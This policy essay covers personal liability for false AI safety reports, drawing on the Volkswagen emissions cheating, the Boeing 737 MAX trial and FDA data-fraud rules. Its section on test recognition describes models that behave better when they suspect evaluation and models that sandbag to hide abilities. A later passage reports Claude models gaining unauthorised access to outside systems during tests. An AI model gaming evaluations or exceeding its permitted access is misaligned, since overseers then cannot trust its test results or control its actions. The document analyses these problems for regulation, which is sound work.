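The best argument for the doctrine is that it stops managers from benefiting when they avoid evidence of a problem. In the 1990s, listeria in meat from a company owned by Sara Lee killed at least fifteen people. A government inspector said that managers had stopped testing once results started coming back positive, but the prosecutor found no evidence that the company knew its meat was contaminated, according to the Marler Blog. If the law requires proof that a manager knew, she can protect herself by stopping the tests, whereas under *Park* stopping them is good evidence of her guilt.

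Opponents can argue that a negligence rule would hold the same manager liable without threatening careful ones. This is hard to answer, and Gruender's reading of *Park* more or less accepts it. Supporters could still say that negligence cases turn into long arguments about what a reasonable executive would have done, and that the company usually knows more about that than the prosecutor. But those problems could be addressed by requiring the manager to prove she was careful, and they don't justify holding her liable if she can.

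The main objection to the doctrine is that it can punish people who did nothing wrong. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *United States v. DeCoster* (2015) describes a brief arguing that the Constitution forbids prison for a strict liability offence. Supporters reply that the convicted managers were rarely blameless. Park had received two letters, and the DeCosters had years of bad test results. Sgambato (2018) found that prosecutors had largely limited these cases to people who allegedly knew of the misconduct or took part in it.

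Sgambato nevertheless wants formal safeguards, because prosecutors could stop holding back. They did not hold back in 2013, when the brothers who ran Jensen Farms pleaded guilty after their melons killed 33 people. The government presented no evidence that the brothers had known of the contamination. They received probation, including six months of home detention. The Senate voted for a safeguard in 1948 that would have limited the crime to wilful or grossly negligent violations, but negotiators from the two houses removed it.

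Strict liability might also drive capable managers away. Few people can judge whether a test of an AI model's biological abilities is sound, and an AI developer's head of safety could probably find a research job with no risk of a criminal record. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Park* that the public may demand a great deal from people who choose to run businesses that affect its health. That may be fair, but qualified people could still turn the job down.

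Food and drug companies have continued to find presidents during eighty years of such liability, but prosecutions have been so rare that this is only weak evidence that people would take the job if a state enforced the rule often. A better reply is that a sensible candidate would refuse to be liable for releases she could not stop, so developers would have to give their head of safety the authority to stop them in order to fill the post.

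The last objection is that a rule used so rarely cannot change much. The Marler Blog counts eighteen American food prosecutions in forty years. Twelve people went to prison, five of them from one peanut company, and most of the twelve faced charges involving fraud or deception rather than strict liability. The article calls this a lottery. Its author earns a living by suing food companies, and the list leaves out drug and device cases like Purdue and Synthes. The low number of cases is equally consistent with the threat working, as supporters could argue, and with companies ignoring it.

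### Moving the rule to AI

None of the three state laws on frontier AI contains a responsible corporate officer rule. An attorney general could argue, as in *Dotterweich*, that a company acts only through people. But the fines for false safety statements apply only to large frontier developers, and running such a company does not by itself make an executive a large frontier developer.

A legislature that wanted such a rule would have to decide what managers must prevent. It could follow the ban on contaminated food and prohibit releasing a model without the safeguards the developer's framework requires. In the biology example, a manager who released a model that scored 27% would be liable if the safeguards required at 25% were missing, even if the report was honest. But a developer whose framework required very little would rarely commit the offence.

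The law could instead punish the false report itself, as the device clause does, or follow the model of misbranding and ban the release of a model with a materially false safety report. A ban on release makes it easier to identify the responsible manager, because someone must have had the power to stop the release. However, it would miss false reports about models that a company uses only internally, so the law would have to punish those reports directly.

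The chief executive would nearly always have the power to prevent a false report. The head of safety would have that power only if the company let her correct the report or delay its publication. The engineer who ran the tests usually would not have it. More than one manager can be responsible for the same violation. Earlier warnings would matter, as they did for Park. These would include the employees' reports that large developers must share with their officers and directors under California and Illinois law.

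The impossibility defence is much harder to apply to AI than to warehouses. In the earlier example, an engineer logged a score of 31% that never reached the report. Someone could have caught the error by comparing the report with the log, so it was clearly preventable. But if a model deliberately underperformed and no known test could reveal it, nobody could have prevented the resulting error.

Many cases would fall in between. Suppose a two-week check catches 60% of models that hide an ability, and a manager skips it. Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that she could have prevented the false report, and a 60% chance of finding the problem is not enough. Careless managers would therefore escape liability along with careful ones while testing methods were immature. If researchers improved the check until it caught 99%, a manager who skipped it would be much more likely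 to be convicted. Managers would be liable in more cases as testing improved, but they would have to guess when a court would start to expect a new method.

Prosecutors could avoid this difficulty by arguing that nobody has to make a false statement. A manager cannot always keep salmonella out of a barn, but she can always remove a sentence from a report or add "our tests could not rule this out". If courts accepted that argument, the impossibility defence would be almost worthless, and signatories would hedge every claim.

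Strict liability should therefore cover only facts that a company can check against its own records, such as which version staff tested and what each run scored. Liability for judgments about danger should still require some fault. A chief executive cannot re-mark 100,000 answers, just as Park could not inspect 874 shops, but she can make sure that someone checks the dozen scores nearest to a threshold against the logs.

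Even for those facts, a civil penalty would probably serve better than a criminal one, and device law already has a model. The U.S. Code allows civil penalties of up to $15,000 per device violation and $1 million per proceeding, before adjustments for inflation, and requires officials to consider how culpable the person was. For violations of the trial registry's rules, it adds a penalty of up to $10,000 a day if the person does not correct the problem within 30 days of being notified.

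Courts have also used the doctrine in civil cases. In *People v. Roscoe* (2008), a California appeals court held officers of a petrol-station company personally liable for civil penalties under the state's rules on underground fuel tanks. In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie* (1978), a pollution case, Canada's Supreme Court held that prosecutors do not have to prove fault for most regulatory offences, but that defendants can escape conviction by proving that they took all reasonable care.

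An AI law could combine these ideas. If a recorded fact in a safety report were materially false, the senior manager responsible would pay a civil penalty unless she proved she had taken reasonable care to check it. The executive who never asked about the 31% run would pay. She would owe nothing if she had ordered the report checked against the logs but an engineer had secretly deleted the run beforehand. She would not risk prison in either case. But the penalty would need to be much larger than $15,000 to matter to the head of a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

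## Who was punished when Volkswagen cheated emissions tests

In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software for cheating emissions tests. The case is a closer precedent for a false AI safety report than contaminated food is, because Volkswagen tested its own product and gave the results to a regulator with a signed statement. Prosecutors had to prove what individual people knew, unlike in the strict liability cases. Two men went to prison in the United States, and trials in Germany are due to continue until the end of 2028.

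### How the cars recognised a test

Each model year, car makers need a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for each group of cars they sell in the United States. A laboratory measures nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, by running the car on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. The pattern is public, so Volkswagen's engineers could write software to recognise it.

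The U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment*, filed against six managers in January 2017, explains how the software worked. When the software detected the pattern of an emissions test, it ran the engine in a mode that met American limits. The rest of the time it cut back the emission controls, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. Prosecutors say the engineers had realised they could not build a diesel that both met the limits and attracted enough buyers. Audi's larger engines, for example, cleaned the exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue, and using less of it on the road allowed a smaller tank and a bigger boot.

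Around 2012, parts began to fail in some customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the software was mistaking ordinary driving for a test and keeping the cars in the clean mode, which strained the exhaust system. They reprogrammed the cars to start in the dirty mode and added a check for whether the steering wheel was turning, since it stays still during a test on rollers. Volkswagen installed the change during routine maintenance in cars it had already sold, and described it as an improvement.

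In applications to the EPA, carmakers had to describe and justify every device that adjusted the emission controls in response to conditions such as speed or temperature. Volkswagen left out the cheating software. With each application, a representative signed a statement that, "to the best of the Volkswagen Group's information and belief", the emission controls would not cause pollution that posed an unreasonable risk to public health, except as the standards allowed.

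Outside researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing three diesel cars on the road. They reported in March 2014 that two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to 35 times the limit. California's Air Resources Board then asked the company increasingly specific questions and ran its own tests. Volkswagen's staff blamed technical problems. "We need a story for the situation!" one of them wrote in May 2015, in an email quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2016) of the engineer James Liang.

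The regulators also threatened not to certify the next year's cars. In August 2015, according to prosecutors, managers approved a script that would conceal the software from the California Air Resources Board at an upcoming meeting. An employee ignored the script and explained that some cars treated their emissions differently on test rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating to regulators on 3 September.

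### Two prison sentences in the United States

The main charge against individuals was conspiracy, an agreement to commit a crime or defraud the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors also accused several managers of wire fraud, the use of electronic messages in a scheme to get money by deceit, which carries up to twenty years.

The charge most like signing a false safety report was brought under the Clean Air Act, which punishes anyone who knowingly makes a false material statement or certification in a required document, or omits material information from one. The maximum prison sentence for this offense is only two years.

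Liang had worked for Volkswagen since 1983. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, he admitted helping to design the software and calibrating it to recognise American tests. He moved to California in 2008 to help launch the cars and attended some of the meetings at which colleagues lied to regulators. Prosecutors had charged him with conspiracy and with making a false statement under the Clean Air Act, but he pleaded guilty only to conspiracy and agreed to cooperate.

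In August 2017 Judge Sean Cox sentenced him to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for no more than three years and $20,000, according to DW's *Detroit court* (2017).

Oliver Schmidt ran the Volkswagen office in Michigan that dealt with American regulators, then became a senior aide to the company's head of engine development. He did not design the cheating software. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison* records his admission that he learned of it in the summer of 2015. On management's instructions, he met regulators twice that August and hid the real reason for the high emissions.

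The FBI arrested Schmidt in January 2017 while he was returning to Germany from a holiday in Florida. He pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to one violation of the Clean Air Act, and Cox sentenced him to 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty. That was the most his plea deal allowed, and the prison term equalled the five-year maximum for conspiracy plus two years for the Clean Air Act violation. Fortune (2017) reported that Cox told Schmidt he had seen the scheme as "your opportunity to shine".

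Schmidt joined the nearly ten-year conspiracy in its last months, yet his sentence was more than twice as long as Liang's. Liang received credit for cooperating, while Schmidt had lied to regulators in person and admitted obstructing justice. Similarly, an AI developer's employee who had no part in a false report could commit a crime after its publication by defending it to officials while knowing it is false.

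Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements. It paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil settlements, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. IAV, an engineering firm that helped with the software, paid $35 million.

### Executives whom American courts could not reach

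American prosecutors had charged thirteen people by early 2019. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Fifth Superseding Indictment* (2018) added Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke, and prosecutors later charged four Audi managers. Most of the thirteen were Germans living in Germany, whose constitution forbids extraditing its citizens to countries outside the European Union.

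The constitutional ban on extradition protected German citizens only if they stayed in Germany. Schmidt was German too, but he had gone to Florida. Giovanni Pamio, a former Audi manager, lived in Germany but was Italian, so the ban did not cover him. The U.S. Department of Justice tried to have him extradited, but he stood trial in Munich instead.

The Munich court convicted Pamio of fraud in June 2023, together with Rupert Stadler, the former chief executive of Audi. Stadler had confessed as part of a deal. He did not admit knowing that the cars were rigged, but he accepted that he had recognised the possibility and let sales in Europe continue. German law treats that state of mind as a form of intent. It resembles recklessness in American law, which would not have met the Clean Air Act's "knowingly" standard. The court gave Stadler a suspended sentence of one year and nine months and ordered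 him to pay €1.1 million.

A court in Braunschweig, Germany, took almost four years to try four other managers. *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (Connor, 2025) reported their convictions on 26 May 2025. *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reported that Jens Hadler, a former head of engine development, was sentenced to four and a half years in prison, and the engineer Hanno Jelden to two years and seven months.

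Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who succeeded Hadler and later ran development for the whole Volkswagen brand, received a 15-month suspended sentence. The fourth manager received a 10-month suspended sentence. None of these convictions was final in late November 2026, because an appeal was still pending.

Winterkorn denies wrongdoing. His trial for fraud and market manipulation opened in September 2024, but an accident interrupted it after a few days. In July 2025 the court halted the case because he was too ill to stand trial, as The Week's *German court suspends diesel scandal trial of former Volkswagen CEO Winterkorn* (2025) reported. In November 2026 it was still unclear whether the trial would resume, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal*.

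According to the same article, prosecutors dropped their case against eight of the eleven people originally accused in another trial, in return for payments. One of them, a former head of Volkswagen's American business, reportedly paid €48,500.

The last major trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees. Prosecutors accuse them of knowing about the software and failing to stop the cars' production and sale. The court has scheduled more than 150 days of hearings, ending in December 2028, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. That is more than 22 years after the engineers began designing the software. An AI developer might release dozens of models in that time, so a law that relies mainly on criminal trials would punish people long after their reports stopped mattering.

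### What the signed statement proved

Signatures played little part in convicting anyone. In the American case, nine of the counts against the managers concerned false statements under the Clean Air Act, each covering one application to the EPA. Prosecutors based those counts on the allegation that the managers had caused an employee of the American subsidiary to submit the applications, not on the managers' own signatures.

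The wording would also have helped the signer, because it referred to the Volkswagen Group's information and belief. A representative who had never heard of the software could sign the statement without lying about their own knowledge.

The list of devices was more useful than the general assurance about public health. Because the application had to describe each device, Volkswagen could not argue that it had no duty to mention the software, and the omission could support a charge even if nobody had signed the assurance. An AI rule should therefore rely more on specific entries, such as the list of test runs, than on a promise that the whole report is true.

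Prosecutors used emails and witnesses as evidence of what people knew. They say that in October 2007, after staff circulated a slide describing the software, Hadler replied that they should "please never present this anywhere". They also allege that in 2012 Neusser and another manager each told engineers to destroy a document explaining how the software worked. Prosecutors would have struggled to learn about those instructions if no one at the meetings had talked.

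In Germany, the fraud convictions rested on deceiving people who bought the cars, and prosecutors did not need a signed certificate for that.

A better certificate might have made more difference with senior executives. In May 2014, according to the indictment, a product safety manager warned an executive that the authorities would probably test the cars for cheating software. Volkswagen later said that staff had put a memo about the road tests in Winterkorn's weekend papers, but it had no record of whether he read it.

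If the law had required him to certify that he had asked why the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, he would have had to ask, refuse to sign, or lie. We cannot tell from the case which he would have done. Signed assurances on the company's behalf, repeated for years, did not stop the people running the scheme.

### Did engineers take the blame for executives?

In October 2015 Michael Horn, the head of Volkswagen's American business, told Congress that a couple of software engineers were responsible. By the end of 2017 American courts had sentenced one engineer and one middle manager to prison, while everyone more senior who had been charged there remained in Germany. The manager, Oliver Schmidt, wrote to the judge before his sentencing that he felt misused by his company.

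People who defend the sentences usually argue that the engineers knew the most. Liang had spent years making the software work, and he helped his colleagues mislead regulators after the road tests. Cox said Liang stayed because he did not want to give up his lifestyle. Both Liang and Schmidt were guilty, so the fair objection is that they received more than their share of the punishment.

Greater knowledge doesn't fully explain why these employees, rather than others, went to prison. According to the indictment, some employees objected to the software in 2006, and a heated meeting about the project followed in 2007. Others raised concerns before the steering-wheel check and asked senior managers for a decision. Hadler and Neusser allegedly approved the work. If that is right, the engineers had made sure their superiors knew, but two of the people imprisoned in the United States were the ones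 American authorities could reach.

The Braunschweig verdict partly corrected this, since the longest sentence went to a head of engine development. But Neusser, who later managed about 10,000 people, avoided prison. In both countries the outcome depended on when each person learned of the software and how well prosecutors could prove it. Senior people often hear bad news in meetings, while engineers record it in technical detail, so the written evidence tends to be strongest against the people with the least power.

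AI developers will have the same imbalance. An engineer's message that "the 31% run isn't in the report" would be strong evidence that she knew about the omission, but her manager may have replied in person and left no record. Sub-certifications with space to record doubts would help. The law should also treat her leniently if she reports the problem before investigators find it, as the Volkswagen employee did when he ignored his script.

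### Why a jury acquitted Boeing's pilot

Mark Forkner was the chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX, an airliner whose crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Before the crashes, he dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials who decided how much training pilots would need. Prosecutors accused him of hiding a change to MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down automatically, because Boeing wanted to save airlines the cost of simulator training.

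The case against Forkner seemed strong. He had told the FAA that MCAS worked only in unusual, high-speed conditions. In November 2016, after seeing it operate at low speed in a simulator, he wrote to a colleague that he had basically lied to the regulators, "unknowingly". Prosecutors argued that he then hid the low-speed operation from the FAA. His lawyers answered that Boeing's engineers had never told him MCAS had changed, that the simulator was unreliable, and that he was a scapegoat.

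In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four charges of wire fraud after deliberating for less than two hours. The judge had already dismissed two other charges.

Jurors do not explain their verdicts, but the case against Forkner was difficult because his message could have been a confession or the reaction of someone who had just discovered that he had been wrong. The emails about Volkswagen's software left less room for doubt, because the software had no innocent purpose and the people writing about it knew what it did.

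A company's admission does not prove the case against an individual employee. Boeing avoided a trial through a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, in which it accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA. Prosecutors still had to prove their case against one of those pilots, Forkner, who had never agreed to Boeing's account. Volkswagen likewise accepted responsibility for its employees' acts when it pleaded guilty.

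The two American convictions in the Volkswagen case are weaker evidence than they look, because Liang and Schmidt both pleaded guilty and no American jury decided whether the emails proved what they knew. Most disputes over AI safety reports will probably look more like Forkner's case. An engineer who writes "I guess we told them the wrong score" may have lied, or may have just found the mistake. What she did next is the important question, and it is easier to answer if the law gives her a deadline for correcting the report.

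### When an AI model recognises a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write code that recognised a test. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because many tests look different from real work. For example, the files may be suspiciously tidy, or an opportunity to misbehave may appear too conveniently.

Since 2025, researchers have found that leading models can often tell test conversations from real ones. Developers have published examples of models writing in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved better when they suspected a test, and misbehaved more when researchers weakened the internal signals linked to that suspicion. Work published in 2026 treats this as a general problem for interpreting safety tests. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the lack of any mention is weak evidence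 that the model thought the conversation was real.

Suppose a developer tests its model in 1,000 conversations, each giving it a chance to disobey a safety rule. In 600 of them, the model writes that it suspects a test, and it disobeys in 2 of those. In the other 400, it disobeys in 20. The overall rate of disobedience is 2.2%, but the rate when the model voices no suspicion is 5%. If its behaviour with real users is more like its behaviour in those 400 conversations, the published figure understates the danger by more than half.

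This comparison does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better, because the conversations that looked most like tests may also have given it less reason to misbehave. The developer could check by giving the model the same tasks in more realistic settings, much as the West Virginia researchers tested the cars on the road. But a developer that saw the split and published only the 2.2% would still be withholding information that an independent expert would want.

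Whether a developer's silence resembles Volkswagen's depends on what its staff know and what the report implies:

| What has happened | Does silence resemble Volkswagen's? |
|---|---|
| Staff trained the model to behave safely only when it detects a test | Yes, almost exactly |
| Staff found that the model behaves much worse when it does not suspect a test, but the report gives only the average | Yes, even though nobody designed the difference |
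| Staff trained the model to stop mentioning tests, and the report presents the missing remarks as proof that it no longer recognises them | Yes, if they know that the remarks prove no such thing |
| Staff saw strong signs of a problem and avoided measuring it so that they would not have to report it | Closer to wilful blindness |
| The model mentioned tests a few times, and a careful check found no change in its behaviour | No, although the report should mention the check |
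| Staff looked for a difference with the best available methods and missed it | No |

Volkswagen built a device to deceive regulators, while an AI developer may discover after months of honest work that its tests unintentionally make its model look safer than it is. Staying silent about that discovery is less blameworthy than building a cheating device, but it misleads readers of the safety report in the same way. Once the developer knows, how the behaviour arose matters more to the size of the penalty than to whether the developer should disclose it.

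The closest parallel with Schmidt would come later, if officials noticed that a model behaved worse with customers than in its tests and asked the developer why. An employee who blamed unusual prompts, while knowing that the model behaved differently because it detected the tests, would be doing what Schmidt did in August 2015.

A law could adapt the EPA's requirement to describe each device by requiring the evaluation report to state how staff checked whether the model recognised the tests, how often it appeared to, and how its behaviour differed when it did. A developer that had not checked would have to say so, and the signatory could not later claim that nobody had raised the question. The law could not require a list of everything in a conversation that might change a model's behaviour, because nobody at the company could write one.

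## Finding false statements and setting the penalty

Researchers who drove three cars on ordinary roads exposed Volkswagen's cheating software, which the company's signed statements had not revealed. A signature deters lying only if the signatory expects to be caught and personally penalized. California's SB 53 is weak on both points, because outsiders can check few of a developer's claims and the company pays the fine.

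### What a lie costs on average

Economists often analyse deterrence with a calculation from Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Someone who cares only about money will lie if the gain is larger than the expected penalty:

> expected penalty = chance of discovery × chance of proof × sanction

Suppose there is a 30% chance that someone discovers a false figure in a safety report, and a one-in-three chance that the state can then prove a violation. SB 53's top penalty is $1 million per violation, so with a combined chance of 10%, the expected penalty is at most $100,000. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in that amount in just over a minute.

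The company would earn most of that revenue whether or not it lied, so the gain from lying is smaller. If an honest report would delay a launch by 30 days and the new model adds 2% to revenue, the lie is worth about $82 million. SB 53's fine for one violation would not deter it even if discovery and proof were certain. With a 10% chance of discovery and proof, the sanction would have to be more than $820 million.

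A company that lies also risks its reputation. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin, 2008) estimated that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost more than seven times as much through damaged reputations as through legal penalties. The effect is probably weaker for safety reports, because investors rely directly on a company's accounts, while a customer who buys a coding assistant may not care that its biology score was wrong.

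The table below applies the 10% chance to several sanctions. It assumes that if the model launches on time, the head of safety will get a $400,000 bonus and the chief executive's shares will gain $20 million in value.

| Sanction | Who bears it | Size | Expected cost | Gain from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53's top fine | Company | $1 million | $100,000 | $82 million |
| Fine of 3% of turnover, the EU's rate | Company | $1.5 billion | $150 million | $82 million |
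| 60-day hold on the next release | Company | $164 million | $16 million | $82 million |
| Personal fine | Head of safety | $500,000 | $50,000 | $400,000 |
| Five-year ban that costs her $1.5 million a year | Head of safety | $7.5 million | $750,000 | $400,000 |
| Return of the gain on shares | Chief executive | $20 million | $2 million | $20 million |

Only the turnover-based fine and the ban outweigh the gain from lying. Taking back the chief executive's gain is not enough, because she keeps it nine times out of ten. Any rule that only recovers the profit is too weak unless discovery is certain.

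The deterrent effect of prison is harder to estimate than that of a fine. An executive willing to risk a fine might refuse even a small chance of two years in prison. But prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt what she knew. If the chance of discovery is 30% and they can prove it in only one discovered case in ten, her overall risk of prison is 3%. Daniel Nagin's review of research on ordinary crime, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), concluded that a higher chance of getting caught deters people more reliably than a longer sentence. Executives may weigh risks more carefully than burglars do, but they probably also consider the chance of getting caught.

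Mistakenly punishing honest signatories also weakens deterrence. If a liar has a 10% chance of being punished and an honest signatory has a 4% chance, lying adds only six percentage points of risk. With a $10 million penalty, lying then raises a signatory's expected penalty by $600,000, rather than the $1 million it would be without mistakes, and each honest signatory faces an expected penalty of $400,000. Better records improve both figures because they help the state convict liars and help honest signatories clear themselves.

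### Who really pays

People who get caught often lose their careers. In *The Consequences to Managers for Financial Misrepresentation* (2008), Karpoff, Lee and Martin followed 2,206 people whom American authorities had held responsible for false company accounts. About 93% lost their jobs by the end of the enforcement action, and 28% faced criminal charges. These penalties are a strong deterrent for anyone who thinks discovery is likely, but the study could not measure how many people lied and were never found out.

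Financial penalties are easier to shift to someone else. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, a company can usually reimburse an officer's fine or settlement if she acted in good faith and reasonably believed she was serving its interests. An officer who deliberately lied would not qualify, but the decision may fall to the company's own directors or lawyers they choose, who have little reason to conclude that a colleague lied.

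Companies also buy insurance for their directors and officers. The policies commonly exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a final court judgment, so an executive who settles can often keep her cover. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of American listed companies had paid damages or legal costs from their own pockets. WorldCom was an exception, where twelve former directors paid about $24.75 million between them because the lead investor insisted on personal payments.

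California's Insurance Code already bars insurers from covering wilful acts and from paying penalties that the Attorney General wins under the unfair competition law. The rule on penalties does not mention SB 53.

A law that fines a signatory should ban the company and its insurers from paying the fine. It should still let the company pay for her lawyer, at least until a court finds that she lied. Otherwise an innocent engineer might settle because she couldn't afford a trial.

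The company could respond by paying signatories more, which would do much less damage than reimbursing their penalties. If the head of safety faces an expected penalty of $50,000 for lying and the company raises her salary by that amount, she keeps the raise whether she lies or not, so lying still costs her $50,000, whereas reimbursement would reduce that cost to nothing.

### How drug regulators punish unreliable data

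The FDA's sanctions for unreliable data grew out of a scandal in the generic drug industry. In the late 1980s, the drug maker Mylan suspected that FDA staff were delaying its applications and favouring its rivals. It hired private detectives, who searched the rubbish of FDA supervisor Charles Chang and found evidence of gifts from a drug company. Chang later pleaded guilty.

Investigators then found fraud in the applications. A generic drug maker has to show that the body absorbs its product in much the same way as the original. Vitarine had given its testers the brand-name drug Dyazide in place of its own copy, so the copy appeared to match. The FDA's reviewers had missed the substitution because the data were real, though they came from the wrong pills. An AI developer would do something similar if it sent an outside evaluator a weaker model under the name of the one it planned to release.

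In 1991 the FDA adopted what it now calls the Application Integrity Policy. If wrongful acts, such as untrue statements of material fact, raise serious doubts about a company's data, the agency can stop reviewing its applications until it has checked whether the data are reliable. To be released from the policy, the company must cooperate with the investigation, identify everyone involved in the wrongful acts and remove them from work the FDA regulates. It must also audit its own applications, usually with an outside consultant, and commit to a plan to correct the problems.

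The FDA can apply the policy without first winning a criminal trial, and the resulting delays hurt a company by costing it sales. But the FDA can still be slow to act. Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian company Ranbaxy, found that drug data had been extensively falsified and contacted the agency in 2005. The FDA applied the policy to one of Ranbaxy's plants in February 2009. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company paid $500 million, but American prosecutors charged none of its executives.

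The Generic Drug Enforcement Act of 1992 requires the FDA to permanently bar anyone convicted of a federal felony connected with the development or approval of a drug. A barred person cannot work "in any capacity" for a company that has an approved drug or a pending application, and companies certify in their applications that they have not used one. A company that knowingly hires a barred person faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and the individual faces up to $250,000. A barred person who gives prosecutors substantial help can have the ban reduced to as little as a year.

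The Act also reaches some managers who were not convicted. The FDA can bar a senior manager for up to five years if a subordinate or colleague committed a felony that undermined drug regulation, and the manager knew about it, or deliberately avoided knowing, and failed to act. This standard is close to wilful blindness, but the manager risks losing a career rather than going to prison.

Before the Act existed, Kun Chae Bae, the former president of a generic drug company, admitted a crime involving an illegal payment to an FDA official. He argued that his lifetime ban under the Act was a retroactive punishment. In *Bae v. Shalala* (1995), a federal appeals court disagreed because the ban's purpose was to protect the drug approval process. That reasoning would help a legislature ban people from AI safety work without a criminal trial. However, a permanent ban for a first offence would be excessive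 where experts still disagree about how to test.

A ban on working at any frontier developer "in any capacity" would also be too broad. There are so few of these companies that the ban could end a researcher's career, and it would bar her from work unrelated to safety reports. A narrower ban could stop her from signing attestations, supervising dangerous-capability tests or approving releases for five years. This would hurt the chief executive much more than the researcher, because approving releases is part of the chief executive's job.

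The Application Integrity Policy is harder to copy because American developers do not need approval to release a model. A state could still require a developer whose data proved unreliable to have an independent evaluator repeat its dangerous-capability tests before each release. In the table, the expected cost of a 60-day hold is less than the gain from lying but more than 160 times SB 53's expected fine. The hold would have to end on a fixed timetable unless the evaluator found a new problem. Otherwise, a regulator could use it to block a product indefinitely.

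### Recovering executives' pay

Two American rules recover executives' pay when a listed company has to correct its accounts. Under section 304 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, if the correction results from misconduct, the chief executive and finance chief must return bonuses, share awards and profits from share sales for the 12 months after the company published the false accounts, even if the misconduct was not theirs. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million even though the SEC had not accused him of taking part in the fraud.

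The second rule, which the SEC adopted in 2022, applies even if nobody did anything wrong. Companies must recover any extra pay that executives received in the previous three years because of the accounting error. They cannot reimburse the executives or pay for insurance against the loss. The rule covers only pay linked to financial measures such as profit or share price, so a false biology score would not trigger it.

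An AI law could recover bonuses for a launch that depended on a materially false safety report. But executives would resist publishing corrections if every correction cost them money. The law should let them keep their bonuses if they correct an honest error on time, and recover twice the bonus if they knowingly leave the error in place. Even the doubled penalty would not deter a liar who had only a 10% chance of having to pay it. Recovering bonuses would mainly stop people from profiting openly from a launch that should not have happened.

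Some developers will soon face securities law anyway. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed a registration statement with the SEC. A company files one before selling shares to the public, and its top executives and most of its directors sign it. Once it takes effect, investors can hold the signers personally liable for material falsehoods in it, unless the signers prove that they investigated reasonably. This liability could cover claims about AI safety, but only investors could recover money, and only for losses on their shares.

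### Keeping records that investigators can use

The chance of discovery depends first on whether any evidence still exists. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company reported three incidents in July, but its search had missed some transcripts. In August, staff noticed the missing set while gathering records to share with METR, and found a fourth incident, which dated from January.

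Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the company found no other case as serious. Outsiders have to trust the company and its model for much of that result. But nobody could have found the January incident seven months later if Anthropic had deleted the transcripts. Having to hand records to an outsider also led staff to notice what their own search had missed.

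State law requires less record-keeping than this. The five-year retention rule in California and Illinois covers only information that developers redact from published documents. A test result that was never in the document was not redacted, so on the natural reading a developer can delete it. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a federal crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison, but routine deletion before anyone suspects a problem is usually lawful.

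A law on attestations should require developers to keep every log of a dangerous-capability test for at least five years. The logs would be cheap to store. If transcripts averaged 100 kilobytes, 481 million of them would take up about 48 terabytes, which fits on a few large hard drives.

The developer could also send the regulator a hash of its logs each week. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The regulator would learn nothing about the logs' contents, but an investigator could later tell whether someone had altered the logs. Hashes can't reveal a run that staff never logged. To find one, an investigator could compare the list of runs with separate records of computer use, where a large test would also leave a trace.

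### What an outside reviewer can confirm

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) shows how much an expert can learn from a document alone. The reviewers used only the internal version of the August 2026 report to assess Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's wishes. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

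Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk being low. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led them to think its monitoring seemed weaker than the public evidence suggested.

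Jurkovic and colleagues could therefore check whether the conclusions followed from the evidence and whether the public version fairly represented the internal one. They could not confirm from the report that its figures matched the test logs, or that staff had included every relevant run. This kind of review would probably have missed a plausible but invented score.

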